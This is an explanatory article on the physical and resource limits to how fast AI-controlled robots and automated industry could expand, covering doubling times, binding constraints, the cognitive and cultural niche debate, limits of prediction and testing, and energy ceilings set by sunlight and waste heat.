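# Physical and resource limits on how far AI and robotics can expand into new environments

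## What limits the spread of machines, and how its speed is measured

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, works out what to do and moves something. Industrial robots do this in factories, where engineers have arranged the floor, the lighting and the parts to suit them. How far and how quickly robots could spread beyond such places depends partly on the artificial intelligence (AI) that controls them. It also depends on energy, metal, components and time, which even a very capable AI would need to build machines and keep them running.

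Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that poor control has so far held robots back more than weak hardware has. The essay considers what would follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. The alternative was to have a person control the machine. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and remotely controlled submersibles have built structures under water. Because each machine needed its own operator, this was worth the cost only where a person could not go. An AI that supplied the control would remove the need for an operator,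 making actuators (devices that turn energy and a command into movement, from the motor in a robot's joint to a machine tool) useful in many more places.

### What counts as a new environment

A machine's environment is the set of physical conditions in which it must work: temperature, radiation, pressure, terrain, available power, communication delay and access for repair. An environment is new to a machine when these conditions differ from what its designers planned for or what its training covered.

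An unfamiliar kitchen is a mild example of a new environment for a robot. The air, temperature and wall sockets are ordinary, but drawers may stick, handles may be in odd places, and a pan may be sitting where the robot needs a clear surface. If the robot gets stuck, a person can pick it up. A damaged nuclear reactor is harsher. Radiation degrades electronics, thick concrete blocks radio signals, rubble covers the floor, and nobody can walk in to free a robot that has snagged its cable. On the Moon, there is no air to carry heat away, the night lasts about two weeks, and a radio command from Earth takes more than a second to arrive. Spare parts have to come by rocket unless they can be made there.

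Better software could solve most of the problems a robot has in a kitchen. On the Moon, even a robot with flawless judgement would need power through the night and a source of replacement bearings, and providing these takes mass, energy and money.

### Ceilings, shortages and delays

Three kinds of limit apply to the spread of machines, and arguments about the subject often go wrong by treating one as another.

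Physical law sets limits that no investment can raise. For example, Earth's size and distance from the Sun determine how much sunlight it intercepts. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, observe that once energy demand equals this flow, no further invention on the ground can increase the supply of renewable energy. A civilization could still collect more sunlight elsewhere in space.

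Shortages of energy, material or parts differ from ceilings because investment relieves them over time. The United States could not switch to very fast industrial growth tomorrow even if robots did all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (Binder, 2026) explains that the US economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but too little machinery and raw metal, "the stuff that makes stuff". More machine shops and smelters would eventually fix this.

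Building, testing, getting permission and adoption all cause delays. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that a new power plant or high-tech factory has a lead time of one to three years, not counting any wait for permits. Tesla's factory in Shanghai was unusually fast at ten months. Diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users and places after it first works, takes longer. The wait for permission is the hardest delay to predict, because it ends as soon as anyone who can grant permission does so. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

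Binder calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive. That seems fair if the question is whether industry will ever expand enormously, but less fair if the question is how fast. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of world output rising ten-thousandfold, but evenly over 80 years. That is about 12% a year, well short of the 30% they call explosive growth. The same rise over 20 years would require nearly 60% a year.

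### Growth rate and doubling time

If a stock of machines grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially. Starting from N(0) machines and growing continuously at rate g per year, the stock after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × e^(gt)

where e is about 2.718. The doubling time T is the value of t at which e^(gt) equals 2, which gives

T = ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g years.

The world's stock of factory robots grows by about 9% a year. At that rate (g = 0.09), it doubles in 0.69 / 0.09 years, or a little under 8 years. At g = 0.60, the doubling time is 0.69 / 0.60 = 1.15 years, or about 14 months. Binder (2026) calculates a rate close to this, 0.59 a year, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* for a fully automated economy that uses present-day American production methods and reinvests everything it makes.

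A continuous growth rate is lower than the yearly percentage in a news report, because growth compounds during the year. At 9% the difference is negligible. At a continuous 60%, the stock is 82% larger after twelve months, so it matters which rate an author means. The table compares both rates with the growth of world energy supply in 2025.

| Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
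|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year (world energy supply) | 41 years | 1.2 times | about 400 years |
| 9% a year (factory robots) | 7.7 years | 2.5 times | 77 years |
| 60% a year (automated economy, calculated) | 14 months | 400 times | under 12 years |

No real stock of machines grows at one rate for long. Growth can slow as shortages develop, and it can also speed up. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the name "industrial explosion" for accelerating growth in which automated factories build more and better automated factories, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A steady rate is still a convenient measure, but it describes growth only over a limited period.

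Knowing the limit on a system's final size is little help in predicting how fast it will grow. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth must radiate into space, so large enough energy use would warm the planet by itself. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) puts the energy use that would cause 12 degrees of warming at about 22,000 terawatts, roughly 1,100 times today's. Energy use would reach that level around 2370 if it grew at 2% a year, but about 250 years earlier, around 2120, if it grew at 7%.

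Even fast growth can run into a limit. Duckweed, a floating plant that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite for its speed, can double its mass in under 48 hours, but it stops spreading at the edge of the pond. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that some resource limit must eventually constrain economic growth, and that the question is whether it will do so soon enough to prevent a period of very fast growth.

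Delays, by contrast, directly reduce speed, and they matter more the faster everything else is growing. If a factory takes two years to build, the steel and machinery tied up in the site could otherwise have grown by about 4% in an economy growing at 2% a year, or more than doubled in one growing at 60% a year. A construction schedule that nobody minds today would therefore seriously slow a fast-growing automated economy, which would have a strong reason to shorten it.

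### Energy use and sunlight

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is 10^12 watts), or about 2,400 watts per person. Nachtrieb and Smith start from 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), which works out to about 20 terawatts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts supply in 2025 above 600 exajoules, or about 19 terawatts, with fossil fuels providing 86% of it. The difference between the two totals is too small to affect any argument about long-run limits.

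Earth receives roughly 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, some 8,600 times the power people use. According to NASA Earth Observatory, sunlight arrives at the top of the atmosphere with an average intensity of about 1,360 watts per square metre on a surface directly facing the Sun. The total is that intensity multiplied by the area of the disc Earth presents to the Sun, which has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and an area of about 127 trillion square metres.

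Machines could not collect all of this sunlight. Earth reflects about 30% of it, the atmosphere absorbs some more, and much of the remainder falls on open ocean. A factor of 8,600 is large by ordinary standards, but it is only about 13 doublings, and doublings are the relevant measure for anything that grows exponentially.

### Binding constraints and systems that copy themselves

Very few projects come close to the limit set by sunlight, because they usually reach a more ordinary limit first. The limit a system reaches first is called its binding constraint. Only one limit binds at a time, so relaxing any other changes nothing.

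Aluminium, for example, is the most abundant metal in Earth's crust, and its ore is plentiful, but smelting it takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. Part 1 of Binder's series identifies this energy, rather than ore, as the binding constraint. Opening new mines would produce no extra metal if the smelters had no more power. Building more power stations would shift the constraint elsewhere, perhaps to the smelters themselves.

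A constraint may also have no effect until a system reaches a certain size. Binder imagines an automated economy in which people must still do one task in every 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow about twentyfold before labour ran short. Someone checking after the first doubling would find no labour constraint. Twentyfold growth takes five years at 60% a year and 33 years at 9%.

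The electricity used in smelting is part of aluminium's embodied energy, the total energy used to make a material or product from raw resources. For a robot, this includes the energy used to mine and refine the ore, shape the parts, make the chips and move everything between plants. Embodied energy matters most when the product is a source of energy. A solar panel adds to the net energy supply only after it has generated as much energy as was used to make it, and the time this takes is its energy payback time.

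A self-reproducing system is a set of machines that together can make all the machines in the set, even if no single machine can copy itself. A foundry, a machine shop and an electronics plant could qualify if together they made the parts for another of each, and for the mines and power stations that supply them. Modern industry already comes close. Steel requires ore, coal and electricity, machinery requires steel, and factories require machinery and concrete. But industry cannot make workers, so Binder regards labour as what limits physical production today. If machines also did the workers' jobs, output could go back into making more of everything that produced it, and the doubling time of the whole system would depend on how long the set takes to build a second set. A single part that the set could not make, or could make only slowly, would then limit the growth of the whole system.

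### What each kind of evidence can show

Calculation from physical law shows what is possible. By 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, working alone, had shown from basic principles that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, the tanks or the guidance system, according to a Fourmilab review of a book by the engineer Eric Drexler. The first satellite flew in 1957, a delay of 54 years that his calculation could not have predicted.

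A design goes further, since it shows what somebody has thought through. Drexler calls design work on things that nobody can yet build "exploratory engineering". It produces an understanding of what later manufacturing could make. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him pointing out that early rocket engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures well before anyone had the skills to make them. A good design lists its parts and masses and shows what is missing, but it can still be wrong in ways that only building the thing would reveal.

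Economic models combine records of real production with an assumption about what changes, so their results are conditional. Binder is open about this. Part 1 assumes full automation and treats a forecast of slow growth as, in effect, a forecast that full automation will not happen. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026), who reposted an interview with Binder, liked the analysis but thought it showed that an industrial explosion is possible without showing much about how likely one is. That seems right. Supply records, by contrast, may understate what is possible. They give the tonnes that miners dug and the parts that factories shipped, and low output may only mean that nobody had offered to pay for more.

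Experiments show what works in a trial, where the experimenters choose the rooms, the objects and the definition of success, and often someone stands by to reset the robot when it fails. If a robot clears the table in nine out of ten unfamiliar kitchens, that is real evidence about how it would perform in similar kitchens, but much weaker evidence about whether a household would keep it for a year.

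Deployment data reflect the effects of breakdowns, repair bills, permits and reluctant customers. They cover more of what matters in practice than any other evidence, but they are tied to the machines and prices of their time. The 9% growth in factory robots and the 60% figure could both be correct, because the first comes from a world in which people still build, program and pay for nearly all the robots, while the second comes from a model in which machines do everything.

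## The argument that engineering understanding can replace biological adaptation

Mammals that moved into the Arctic evolved thick fur and layers of fat over many generations. People who moved there sewed coats. The case for expecting capable AI to work where no body or earlier machine could begins from this difference, and it has four premises:

1. Other species enter a new habitat mainly by evolving to fit it.
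2. Humans entered nearly every habitat on land by making tools, which they could do because they understood causes and effects.
3. An AI with a better understanding of causes could design bodies and equipment for still more environments.
4. Machines need no air or food, and they can work outside the narrow range of temperatures that human bodies tolerate.

Some animals build things, but each species inherits its own design. The online essay *General intelligence* cites bees and beavers, which are born with the instinct to make hives and dams. A person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside it.

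### The cognitive niche

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", a way of living that depends on working out how things behave. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains their reasoning in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that benefits from keeping it. Prey therefore evolve speed or armour, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them in turn evolve sharper weapons and livers that break down toxins. Humans can invent a trap or a cooking method and improve it within a lifetime, while the plants and animals they eat can respond only by evolving over generations.

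Pinker illustrates this with an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon recorded among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters found a burrow and could tell from the insects at its entrance that it was occupied. They filled it with smoke and dug several holes without success. One man then tied a knot in a long vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it. The others put their ears to the ground, dug where they heard the knot rattling, and this time found the armadillo on the first try. The hunters combined knowledge from earlier generations with techniques they improvised.

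Biologists often describe a niche as a range of physical conditions, such as temperature and altitude, or as a particular mix of other species. The cognitive niche consists instead of the opportunities an environment offers to a creature that can model how that environment works, so its definition does not confine it to the savannah, or even to Earth.

Part of the theory applies less well to the Moon. Tooby and DeVore were explaining how humans overcome the defences of other living things, and much of the human advantage came from inventing faster than prey could evolve. The Moon has no living things to outpace or eat, so that advantage disappears. The ability to model causes would still be useful there, but it would have to be used to produce power and spare parts rather than food.

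### From hunters to machines

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on the same school of psychology in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which placed his account of general intelligence within a framework by Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. He and Nate Soares later gave a compact version of the argument in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their page *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* points out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea surface. Humans have flown faster and gone deeper in metal vehicles they designed, although natural selection never favoured ancestors who could do either.

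Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Roughly, they call one mind more general than another if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they have no way to measure that range. This weakens the third premise, because although the step from apes to humans opened up many habitats, we can't calculate how many more a further step would open without such a measure.

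Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, applies the argument to places where little lives. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), he estimates that plants and algae capture about 10^14 watts, roughly a thousandth of the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere. One reason is that nutrients sink, so most of the ocean's surface is nearly barren and life is concentrated where currents bring nutrients back up. A civilisation could build pumps to raise them from the seabed, which no plant or animal can do, and could use solar power to desalinate seawater and irrigate the Sahara.

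Engineers might solve the nutrient problem better than evolution has in billions of years, because they can plan ahead. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), Shulman notes that evolution has no foresight, and that a trait spreads only if it helps its owners leave more descendants now. Half a pump raises no nutrients, so a lineage slowly evolving one would gain nothing along the way, whereas an engineer can spend years on something that is useless until it works.

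Using understanding also requires a way to act on the world. Shulman observes that whales have large brains but no hands, which limits what those brains can do for them. Human ancestors had gripping hands and walked upright before their brains grew large, and Pinker suggests that being able to make and carry things made it more useful to imagine them. Industrial machinery has developed in a similar order, if Binder is right that strong, precise arms came decades before anything that could control them well. The third premise therefore depends on suitable actuators as well as intelligence.

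### The cultural niche

The most serious challenge to the argument is to its second premise. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, agree that humans spread over the globe with tools. People left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago and by 5,000 years ago were living in virtually every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands. Genetic change played only a small part. They also accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning. But they deny that any individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one of these habitats. On their account, people survive because they learn from others, and knowledge builds up over many generations.

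The Central Inuit of Arctic Canada show how much there is to learn about living where winter temperatures average between −25°C and −35°C. They made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed waterproof boots with needles that left holes narrower than the thread. There were no trees to burn, so they carved lamps from soapstone and fuelled them with seal fat. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find its breathing hole in the ice, smell whether the seal was still using it and probe the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of the hole with snow, hung a bit of down over the gap and stood motionless, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

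In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. He had a select crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short, the crew abandoned the ships and tried to walk to safety. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Inuit name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", and the Central Inuit had raised their children in the region for at least 700 years, according to Boyd, in *Culture*.

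Starting in 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island. He sought out the local Netsilik Inuit, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

Boyd and colleagues treat expeditions like Franklin's as natural experiments, but his has confounding factors. Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning from tinned food had weakened the men, which made them less able to invent ways to survive. The party of 129 also needed far more food than a small Inuit camp or Amundsen's small crew, so many of them might have died even with local knowledge.

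The history of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland is better evidence because it compares the same people at different times. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, bows and arrows, fish spears and the long entrance tunnels that keep snow houses warm. For about 40 years they could not hunt caribou, and they caught few char even though the streams were full of them. They remembered that kayaks and bows had existed but could not recreate them. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their declining population began to grow. These changes are hard to explain by anything other than the loss and return of knowledge.

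A group can accumulate designs that none of its members could invent, partly because small improvements are easier to find than large ones. A small random change to a fairly good bow has about an even chance of making it shoot better, whereas a large random change will nearly always ruin it. Each generation can start from the previous generation's best bows and make another small change.

People can also copy what works without knowing why. A young hunter whose uncle's bow shoots farther may copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, even if only the plaiting matters. West Greenland's kayaks acquired their keels in a similar way. In the 1820s, hunters there could not fire guns from their kayaks because the boats veered off course before the hunters could aim. A respected hunter, Jens Reimer, imitated European ships by fixing a half-submerged board to his kayak's stern,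 but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger men made poor copies and, embarrassed by them, hid the boards below the waterline. The hidden boards kept the kayaks straight, and hunters improved them over the next 50 years.

Reimer did have a theory about what a rudder might do, so causal reasoning also played a part. Pinker, meanwhile, counts learning from others as an essential part of the cognitive niche. The two accounts differ over how much individual insight contributes, and the origin of human intelligence may not settle the question. *The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that advanced cognition evolved because natural selection favoured people who could pass culture on efficiently. For the argument about AI, the safest conclusion is that tools opened new habitats to humans, but that those tools embodied more knowledge than any one person understood.

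### How far the reply applies to AI

An AI would be in a much better position than Franklin's crew in one respect, because it starts with much of the accumulated culture that Boyd and colleagues say an isolated individual lacks. Shulman notes that developers already train models on more text than a person could read in thousands of years. This text includes a large part of what people have recorded about engineering.

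It could also keep that knowledge more easily. Small human groups lose skills when the few people who have them die. Shulman mentions Tasmania, whose small, isolated population lost some fishing techniques. He thinks human progress took off when people began to accumulate techniques faster than they lost them. A trained AI can be copied with all its skills, so a disaster like the epidemic that struck the Polar Inuit would erase those skills only if it destroyed every copy and backup.

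Unwritten knowledge is harder to acquire. People learn how a sound seam feels and how safe ice looks mostly through practice. Ethnographers have since recorded some of this knowledge, and one book on hunting in northern Alaska has four chapters on ice. But reading a description may not give the reader the skill. The Polar Inuit had seen or heard of kayaks and still could not build one. An AI that has learned a great deal about welding from text could similarly be unable to weld, at least until it has controlled a torch and seen the results.

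Amundsen learned from the Netsilik, who already had the skills he needed. AI developers can do the same by recording welders, divers and machine operators at work. This should help in any environment where people already work, including many dangerous ones. But no one has worked on the surface of Mars, so there are no experienced workers to learn from. In a new environment like this, even the best-informed AI would have to discover things no one yet knows, and how fast it could do so would depend on how much it could predict without trying things out.

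### Limits on prediction

Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) argue that unpredictable environments limit the value of intelligence. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) summarises their case. Past a certain point, a planner must spend exponentially more resources to evaluate a rapidly growing number of possibilities. Noise also accumulates over time, which makes long forecasts unreliable even if the model is good.

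Weather forecasting shows why. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially, as a stock of machines can. Suppose the initial measurements are wrong by d(0), the error grows at rate g, and a forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerable limit D. The useful length of the forecast is then

T = ln(D / d(0)) / g

Forecast length grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurements extend a forecast very little. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely lengthens the forecast by only about 20 days.

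Sotala accepts that such limits are real but replies that humans may be nowhere near them, so an AI could still predict much better than people do. Shulman concedes more about the limits of forecasting but thinks they matter less. He suggests that an economy a trillion times larger might extend local weather forecasts by only a week or so. Such an economy could still build a million times as many machines, because repeating a known industrial process does not require better prediction.

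Engineers also avoid much of the problem by adding safety margins, so that a structure can withstand loads they cannot forecast exactly, and by using sensors to correct errors as they occur. A walking robot does not need a forecast of where every stone will be in an hour if its sensors can find the next foothold. Chaos seriously limits planning a century ahead, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that machines could operate on rough ground or in deep water.

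### The need for physical trials

Ignorance of a new place is harder to overcome than chaos, because the only remedy may be to go there and try something. The forum post *Limits to Learning* compares real engineering with the board game Go. The program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience in days by playing against itself. The rules of Go provide a perfect simulation of the game, so the program could generate as much experience as it needed, but there is no perfect simulation of a rocket. Before the Moon landings, astronauts trained in simulators and experimental vehicles, sometimes with fatal results, and engineers had the budget to keep building rockets that failed until they learned enough to succeed.

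A second forum post, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, describes what this might mean for an AI asked to design a fusion power plant. The AI would probably start from known ways of confining hot plasma and run imperfect simulations. It would then choose the experiments it expected to learn the most from. Its choices could be much better than a human team's, but it would still have to build the apparatus and wait for the results.

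More equipment can speed up testing. Testing 1,000 seal designs for a week each would take about 19 years with one test rig but ten weeks with 100. Simulation could reduce the time further by ruling out bad designs beforehand, if the relevant physics is well understood. But extra rigs do not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten rounds of redesign that each need a six-month test take five years, however many rigs are available. The speed of learning thus depends largely on the number and length of these rounds. A more capable AI could reduce the number by learning more from each round, but it could not shorten a test that has to last six months.

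The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that much of this learning can happen in parallel. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations rely heavily on tacit knowledge, so AI developers will have to gain experience separately in each sector and sometimes in each organisation. Where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars, safety also limits the scale of early trials. Their objection is strongest in places full of people. A hundred digging machines on an empty plain could fail repeatedly without hurting anyone, and share what they learned. However, replacing a broken machine in a remote place may take a ship or a rocket.

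The type of task matters too. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters, test pilots and soil judges develop real expertise, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists tend not to. People in the first group usually face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Forecasters develop expertise even though chaos limits how far ahead they can predict. By the same reasoning, robots should improve quickly at gripping and digging, where failure is obvious within seconds. They would learn much more slowly how to make a bearing that lasts ten years, unless engineers found a reliable way to speed up the wear.

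### Where the premises stand

The first of the four premises is well established. Boyd and colleagues accept the contrast with other species, and in *The cultural evolution of technology* they describe locally adapted technology as crucial to humanity's rapid expansion. The second premise is right about the tools but overstates the role of individual understanding. The argument survives this correction because an AI could inherit most written knowledge and add to it through trials, but those trials, and the time they take, become central to the argument.

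The fourth premise is true but easy to overrate. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that machine minds would never need to sleep or eat. These minds would still need electricity and cooling, and their bodies would need spare parts. A human body runs on about 100 watts and heals many of its own injuries, which would be hard for a robot far from a workshop to match.

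The third premise remains open, and general reasoning about intelligence cannot settle it. Trials in unfamiliar homes can test whether a robot's skills carry over to places where it was not trained, while machines in reactors, in the deep sea and on Mars provide evidence about whether the hardware lasts. To spread far beyond human industry, machines must also be able to replace themselves, and designs for self-copying factories are meant to make that possible.

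## Ceilings set by physical law: sunlight, waste heat and the speed of light

Machines that could replace themselves would still need energy, and physical law limits how much they could use. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how soon steady growth would reach five such limits. Three are on Earth: the stock of fuel, the planet's capacity to shed waste heat, and the sunlight that falls on it. The fourth is the Sun's total output, and the fifth is the speed at which a civilisation could travel to other stars.

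When these limits would be reached depends mainly on how fast energy use grows. World electricity use has been growing by about 3% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith argue that AI could raise this to 15%, the rate at which AI's electricity use has grown over the past five years. They then apply these rates to all the energy the world uses. This step is doubtful because most of that energy is not electricity, but the arithmetic that follows is sound.

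### The time to reach a ceiling

If energy use starts at U and grows continuously at rate g, it meets a ceiling C after t years, when U × e^(gt) = C. Dividing by U and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(C / U) / g

Doubling the growth rate halves the time to reach a ceiling, but doubling the ceiling adds only one doubling time, which is 23 years at 3% growth and less than five at 15%. Estimates of the world's current power use differ, at 19 or 20 terawatts, but the choice between them changes the date by less than two years, even at 3% growth.

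Fuel needs a slightly different formula because it is a stock, which runs out when total use equals the initial amount. For a stock R, the time is ln(1 + gR/U) / g. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for coal, oil, gas and uranium add up to about 644,000 exajoules. That would last a thousand years at today's rate of use, but only 115 years at 3% growth and 34 at 15%.

Each cubic metre of seawater contains about 33 grams of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel. The deuterium in the oceans holds over 20 million times as much energy as the other fuels combined, enough for 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. If energy use grew by 15% a year, it would run out in 147 years.

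The table gives the dates that follow from Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, counting from 2026.

| Limit | Reached at 3% growth | Reached at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| All fuel on Earth, including deuterium | 2706 | 2173 |
| Waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100°C | 2359 | 2093 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | 2329 | 2087 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 3046 | 2230 |
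| Expansion to other stars reaches the speed of light | 3369 | 2263 |

The fuel limit comes first in the paper, but heat would stop growth long before the fuel ran out. In the last year of burning deuterium at 15% growth, the world would release about 600,000 times as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. To radiate that heat away, the planet would have to be hotter than the Sun's surface.

### How much waste heat Earth can shed

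Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, or roughly 240 watts per square metre of its surface. To keep a steady temperature, it must radiate the same amount back into space.

The power an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which scientists measure in kelvin (K), starting from absolute zero. Earth can therefore shed extra heat by warming slightly. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this to estimate the warming ΔT from a given amount of added heat:

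ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T is the starting temperature, Q is the added heat per square metre and F is the sunlight absorbed per square metre. When Q is much smaller than F, the temperature rises by about T × Q/(4F).

Adding heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would raise Earth's absolute temperature by about a quarter of 1%. That much heat is 2.4 watts per square metre, or about 1,200 terawatts, some 60 times what the world uses now. Earth radiates to space at an average temperature of about 255 K, so the warming would be roughly 0.6 K. Balbi and Lingam instead use the average surface temperature, 288 K, which gives 0.7 K.

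Neither figure includes feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against detailed climate simulations of the waste heat that the continental United States and western Europe might produce by 2100. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K, so the formula seems somewhat low but roughly the right size.

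Today's waste heat is 0.04 watts per square metre, far less than the effect of greenhouse gases, which Balbi and Lingam put at 2.7 watts per square metre. At 60 times today's energy use, waste heat would nearly equal that effect. With continuous growth of 3% a year, total energy use would reach that level in about 136 years, around 2162. At 15%, it would take 27 years, until 2053.

The next table extends the calculation to greater warming, using the surface formula without feedbacks. Its 1.3% column uses the rate at which world energy demand grew in 2025.

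| Warming from waste heat | Energy use | Multiple of today's | Years at 1.3% | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 K | 1,200 TW | 60 | 315 | 136 | 27 |
| 6 K | 10,500 TW | 525 | 482 | 209 | 42 |
| 42 K | 88,000 TW | 4,400 | 646 | 280 | 56 |
| 85 K (surface at 100°C) | 221,000 TW | 11,000 | 716 | 310 | 62 |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6 K because ecological models suggest that rapid warming of that size could collapse biodiversity worldwide. With 42 K of warming, the planet could enter a "moist greenhouse" state and lose much of its water. The last row is Nachtrieb and Smith's "Kelvin limit", though they calculate that 15% growth would reach it in 67 years rather than 62. Their result matches a starting temperature of 255 K, which is further below boiling than the real surface temperature.

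Boiling is an odd choice of limit, because Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100°C, as *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out. The heat ceiling also applies to people and other living things more than to machines, many of which could be built to run at oven temperatures. An economy that did not depend on a habitable Earth could therefore keep growing past the point at which people and other living things needed it to stop.

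Naudé (2026) does a similar calculation in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* and finds that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would boil the oceans in about 414 years. He then supposes that an artificial superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year, and gets about 26 years. The second figure contains a slip. Naudé multiplies the 35% by 0.9 to allow for a looser link between energy and output, which gives 31.5%, but then divides by 35%. The intended rate gives 30 years. The 0.9 is itself questionable because it is a correlation, which does not measure how much extra energy each extra unit of output needs.

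### Electricity growth and energy growth

All the early dates depend on total energy use growing at 15% a year, far faster than it is growing now. According to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but world electricity demand rose by about 3% and total energy demand by only 1.3%.

These rates differ so much because each covers only a small part of what the next one covers. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that data centres used about 2% of the world's electricity in 2025 and that electricity makes up about a fifth of energy supply. Data centres therefore account for roughly 0.4% of energy use, or 0.08 terawatts, and their 17% growth added less than a tenth of a percentage point to the growth of total energy use.

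If data centres' energy use kept growing at 15% a year, it would take 64 years to reach 1,200 terawatts by itself, rather than the 27 years calculated from today's total energy use. Every other date based on the 15% rate would also move back by about 37 years, the time data centres would need to reach that total. A simulation in Nachtrieb and Smith's paper partly corrects the starting point by giving AI and everything else separate growth rates, of 15% and 2%. There, solar panels cover the land and sea in about 2100, and deuterium lasts until 2200.

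Electricity use can also grow without adding to total energy use. An electric car draws power from the grid but burns no petrol, and its motor wastes much less energy than an engine does, so replacing petrol cars with electric ones may reduce total energy use.

Data centres may not be able to keep growing at their present pace for decades. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that their consumption will double by 2030, growth of about 14% a year, but adds that shortages of turbines, transformers and chips are already slowing construction. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves say that more expensive electricity, more efficient computers and a shortage of training text could slow growth.

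Extrapolations like this can go wrong because growth rates change. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote that, at the growth rate of the time, the heat people produced would be comparable with the Sun's in less than two hundred years, which implies growth of about 5% a year. His physics was right, but energy use has grown more slowly than that. It has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1964, by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, and by 1.4% a year over the decade before 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

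For total energy use to rise by 15% a year, mines, smelters, factories and vehicles would have to expand at about that rate too. The past growth of data centres is not evidence that they will, so the 15% case is better read as a mild version of the industrial explosion.

### Why solar power adds less heat

Burning coal or fusing deuterium releases stored energy, which adds heat that Earth would not otherwise have to shed. But the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight that reaches a solar panel and turned it into heat anyway. The panel converts some of that energy into electricity, which becomes heat wherever someone uses it. Wind and hydroelectric power also draw on energy the Sun has already supplied.

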